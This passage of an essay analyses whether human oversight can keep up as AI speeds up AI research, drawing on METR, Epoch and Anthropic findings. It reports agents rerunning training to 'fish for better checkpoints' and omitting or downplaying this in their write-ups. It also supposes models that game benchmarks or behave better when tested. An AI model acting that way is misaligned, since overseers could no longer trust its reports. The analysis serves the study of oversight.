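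| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 18% | 20% |
| 27% | 2.9x | 3.6x | 29% | 36% |
| 10% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 53% | 92% |
| 5% | 6.9x | 16.8x | 69% | 100% |

A faster AI therefore helps little until people have much less left to do. It also matters which work they stop doing. Here is one made-up team whose human share comes to 27%:

| Work | Hours before AI | Human share | Hours with AI, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading agents' records | 20 | 5% | 2.9 |
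| Reviewing code | 30 | 20% | 8.4 |
| Evaluations | 25 | 30% | 9.25 |
| Investigating incidents | 10 | 50% | 5.5 |
| Alignment research | 15 | 50% | 8.25 |
| Total | 100 | 27% | 34.3 |

Incidents and alignment research took 25% of this team's time before AI and take 40% afterward. Automating the rest of the record reading would save less than one more hour, while halving the human share of alignment research would save more than three.

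Better tests and clearer evidence lower v because they let a person judge each result sooner. Misleading reports from the AI raise it, as do rules that require a person to approve certain decisions. A team can also lower v by checking only a sample, but this lowers the standard of the team's work unless the sample catches nearly as many faults as checking everything would.

The formula also assumes that all human hours grow in proportion to the output, but some are fixed. Someone who spends a week writing criteria for an AI that reads agents' records doesn't need ten weeks when there are ten times as many records. If all 27 human hours were fixed, the team could cover all of a tenfold output in its original 100 hours, with 27 for the people and 73 for the rest. If 12 of the 27 were fixed and the other 15 grew with the output, it could cover about 39% in the same time.

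### How fast is AI research speeding up?

To keep up, overseers would have to speed up about as much as the work they oversee. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that its models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It would not be surprised if the true rate of improvement were 1.3 or 3 times the old one, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

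The main published evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

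Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI.

The assessment was itself oversight work, and it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about 28 weeks of one person's time, including about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR used AI mainly to analyse data, but says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

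The two organisations also differed over whether Anthropic had met a threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's August assessment that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, while Cotra read METR's assessment as a sign that it already had. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

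Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as better methods. If growth in computing power supplies 40% of normal progress and doesn't change, better methods supply the other 60%. For total progress to double, methods have to contribute 160% of normal progress, so they have to improve 2.7 times as fast. But researchers also need computing power to test new methods. If labour and computing power matter equally in this research and computing power stays fixed, the researchers have to get about 7 times as much done (2.7 squared).

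Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, rising to perhaps 10 because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But METR's first trial is a reason to be careful with such reports, since the developers in it believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

The amount of extra oversight needed depends on what people oversee. If models improve twice as fast and overseers only evaluate the models, their work may roughly double, which a 2.9x speedup would cover. But stronger models may also need harder tests. If overseers have to check everything researchers produce, a 2.9x speedup would let them check only 36% of the code after an eightfold rise like the one Anthropic reported.

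Some of that code may hardly matter. Kwa suggests AI might make people more than 20 times as fast at writing low-stakes code that is 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Reviewers could reasonably skip reviewing a script that draws a chart for one meeting. But a script with little research value can still delete a shared dataset, so low value alone isn't a good reason to skip the review.

### A test of whole research projects

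Research at Anthropic is speeding up, with people choosing projects and correcting mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of what agents can do alone. Each agent had 3,000 hours on graphics chips to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access, and neither of the models running them had seen the paper that introduced the human method.

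GPT-5.6 Sol's method reached 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's method would have reached 35% on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied earlier methods.

Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would eventually make a useless method look good. Their records show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all.

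Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an AI's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it. The same applies to safety research. If an overseer can't trust a write-up, the time spent on the raw results counts toward v.

This was only one research problem, and Epoch's researchers chose a human success as the standard, so even good human teams would often fail to match it. Newer models scored higher, but their scores aren't a clean measure of invention because they seem to have memorised the paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, using a partial version of the human method without attribution. The newer models still didn't fully solve the task, so carrying out a known idea remains difficult for them.

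In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch tested AI on its own staff's work, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% on average. Hong and colleagues note that testing AI this way is more work than running most standard benchmarks, so evaluators may have to spend more time on each test just as new models start to appear more often.

### What laboratories have automated in alignment research

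AI companies have had better results when a computer can score the research. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in April 2026, the problem was how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. This setup stands in for a future in which people supervise AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

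Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The researchers worked fewer hours, but few employers could buy 800 hours of expert research for that price.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical. They also say that a shortage of human researchers holds back alignment, because there are many more promising directions than people to pursue them. Agents could ease that shortage for well-specified problems like this one. But people had already done the part that is hard to delegate, which was choosing a problem that mattered and a score that measured progress on it.

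In August, Anthropic reported a broader attempt, in which Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for common alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These benchmarks let an agent test one idea after another without asking a person. However, Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

One difficulty is that a model can improve on a benchmark without improving anywhere else. Suppose a model lies in 10% of ordinary conversations. If training teaches it to recognise the benchmark's questions, it could lie in only 1% of the tests and still lie as often as before in ordinary conversations. The agent that did the training would report a success, and someone would need another way to measure lying to check whether the success was real.

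The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol trained the smaller Luna model on its own from a fairly underspecified prompt. This suggests that specifying a task may take less effort as models improve, at least when the goal is familiar and easy to score, as it is when training a better model. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic says people now make less than 10% of the decisions about research direction.

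We can't calculate v from that percentage, because some decisions take much longer than others. A person might settle 50 experiment settings in a minute and then spend a week deciding which kinds of deception to look for. The percentage also doesn't measure how independently people make the decisions left to them. In Anthropic's trial with statisticians, people often adopted the agent's choices as their own.

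### The case that full automation is near

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to take over nearly all of this work soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. As recently as August, the most aggressive forecaster in the group gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

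METR's assessment was the main reason Lifland and colleagues changed their minds. They calculate that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that happening by November 2026 below 4%.

Several simple methods give similar dates for the milestone. If AI's research taste (its sense of which experiments are worth running) keeps improving at the recent rate, the milestone arrives by late 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated also gives late 2027. Extending staff estimates of their own speedup gives mid-2028, though Lifland and colleagues accept that staff may be too optimistic. Most of these methods leave out the extra speed from automation itself. They also aren't independent, since they rely heavily on one company's data.

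If the forecast is right, oversight would probably be automated too. An AI that chooses experiments better than the best people could presumably also choose safety experiments, design evaluations and investigate incidents. The human share of the work would then fall because people would have little to add. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes self-improving AI seriously but disputes that any milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

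Lifland and colleagues don't expect this to make AI safe. They say companies are not on track to align such a researcher, and they call for a pause or a much slower pace. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. An AI might be able to do all the oversight work, but someone would first need good reason to trust it.

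### The case that oversight will lag behind

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people misjudge in consistent ways. An agent can make a mistake on such a task and still satisfy every human reviewer, because the reviewers are likely to have the same blind spot.

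One of these tasks is deciding what to measure. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can't safely test whether a powerful AI would do serious harm by putting it where it could. They have to measure something else, such as honesty, and infer the rest. Suppose 20 studies all find that a model answers questions honestly. If honest answers don't predict how the model acts when it controls a company's servers, all 20 studies could be accurate and the conclusion drawn from them could still be wrong. More agents would produce more studies without making that inference more reliable.

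Oversight also includes steering a whole body of research, which means judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole has gaps. Gaps are hard to notice because nobody has written a paper about them.

Mistakes are easier to correct in capabilities research than in alignment research. If a company adopts a bad training method, the model's scores or the company's revenue will fall, and its researchers can try again. But if it accepts a bad safety assessment, the first clear sign of the mistake may be the harm that the assessment was supposed to rule out. AI could therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, even if it were equally good at both.

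The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he writes that "we have a real shot" but that there are many ways to fail. He separates empirical alignment research, where experiments provide feedback, from conceptual research, where people have to judge arguments. Empirical research should be easier to evaluate and therefore easier to automate, and progress there could help with the conceptual problems. Anthropic's April experiment fits the first half of this plan, since agents did well on an empirical problem with a clear score.

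Better experiments might reveal which measures of honesty predict what a model does later. Researchers could then test some things they now have to judge, but they can't run experiments on situations that are too dangerous to try. How far oversight lags therefore depends on how much of the remaining work they can turn into experiments, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### The case that people and institutions set the pace

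Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a clear test of success and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes the two agent-written papers that expert reviewers rejected.

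Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They think this should prompt people to ask whether trials can be faster without becoming less safe. Oversight has similar delays. Before its staff could begin, METR needed access to Anthropic's data and an agreement about what it could publish. A faster model wouldn't have shortened those negotiations much, but standard agreements for outside evaluators might shorten future ones.

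Kapoor and colleagues also see alignment as only one of many defences, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected. If hospitals and banks can withstand more failures, overseers don't have to catch every one before release. How much oversight is enough therefore depends partly on resilience, which a calculation of speed leaves out.

The argument that institutions slow automation applies best where adopting AI depends on other organisations. An AI company can change its own research process without waiting for hospitals or courts, so it could automate much of its work before any outside institution slows it down. The company might also let AI approve AI's work to stay ahead of competitors. In that case, institutions would slow the independent checks much more than the research.

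### What the disagreement is about

All three camps can accept METR's estimate that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled. They also agree that today's safeguards are not enough for what may be coming. They disagree about what happens on tasks that nobody can score.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect AI's research taste to keep improving until it passes that of the best people. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that success on well-specified tasks carries over to open-ended research. Repeating tests like Epoch's with new models and new problems should help settle the disagreement. If agents begin to produce methods as good as unpublished human ones, and to describe them honestly, the AI Futures Project's forecast will look much stronger.

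That result wouldn't fully answer Bowkis and colleagues, because a new training method can be tested directly. They worry about wrong research that convinces good reviewers. To test for that, researchers would need safety questions whose answers they know but the agents and reviewers don't, such as whether a model has a fault deliberately trained into it. Even then, a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

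They also differ over whether anyone can make AI companies wait. A rule that a person must approve each major training run raises v, so it slows oversight. But if the company can't start the run without approval, the rule slows research too. Overseers working 2.9 times faster could still cover everything if output grew 2.9 times instead of tenfold. Lifland and colleagues want to slow development for a similar reason, although without a slowdown they expect much faster progress than Kapoor and colleagues do.

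### What the programming trials can tell us about oversight

The break-even arithmetic from the productivity trials applies directly to oversight work, and tacit knowledge probably plays the same role. An experienced overseer who can spot a problem in two minutes gains little from an AI that takes one minute to instruct and another to check.

Selection effects probably apply here too. Just as programmers gave AI the tasks that suited it, laboratories automate alignment problems that can be scored, because agents can work on those. A score of 0.97 on one such problem is good evidence about similar problems but a poor guide to alignment research as a whole.

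We can't use percentages like the 19% slowdown with early-2025 tools to predict how much slower or faster an overseer would be with late-2026 models. Oversight also differs from fixing bugs in that nobody would read most agents' records by hand, so AI can add checks that wouldn't otherwise exist, even if it doesn't speed up existing ones.

In other ways, oversight is harder than programming. A model may behave better during a test, while a bug doesn't change because someone is looking for it. Users often report a bug within days if the developer misses it, but an overseer who misses a sign of deception may never find out, and so has little chance to learn which checks work.

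Saving time is also the wrong goal if the number of missed faults keeps rising. Suppose a team reviews 100 agent records, ten of which contain a serious fault, and finds eight of the faults. Output then grows tenfold, to 1,000 records with 100 faults. By hand, the team can still review only 100 records and finds about eight faults, while with AI it reviews all 1,000 and finds 50. A randomised trial would correctly show that AI made the team about six times as productive, even though the number of missed faults had risen from two to 50 as output grew.
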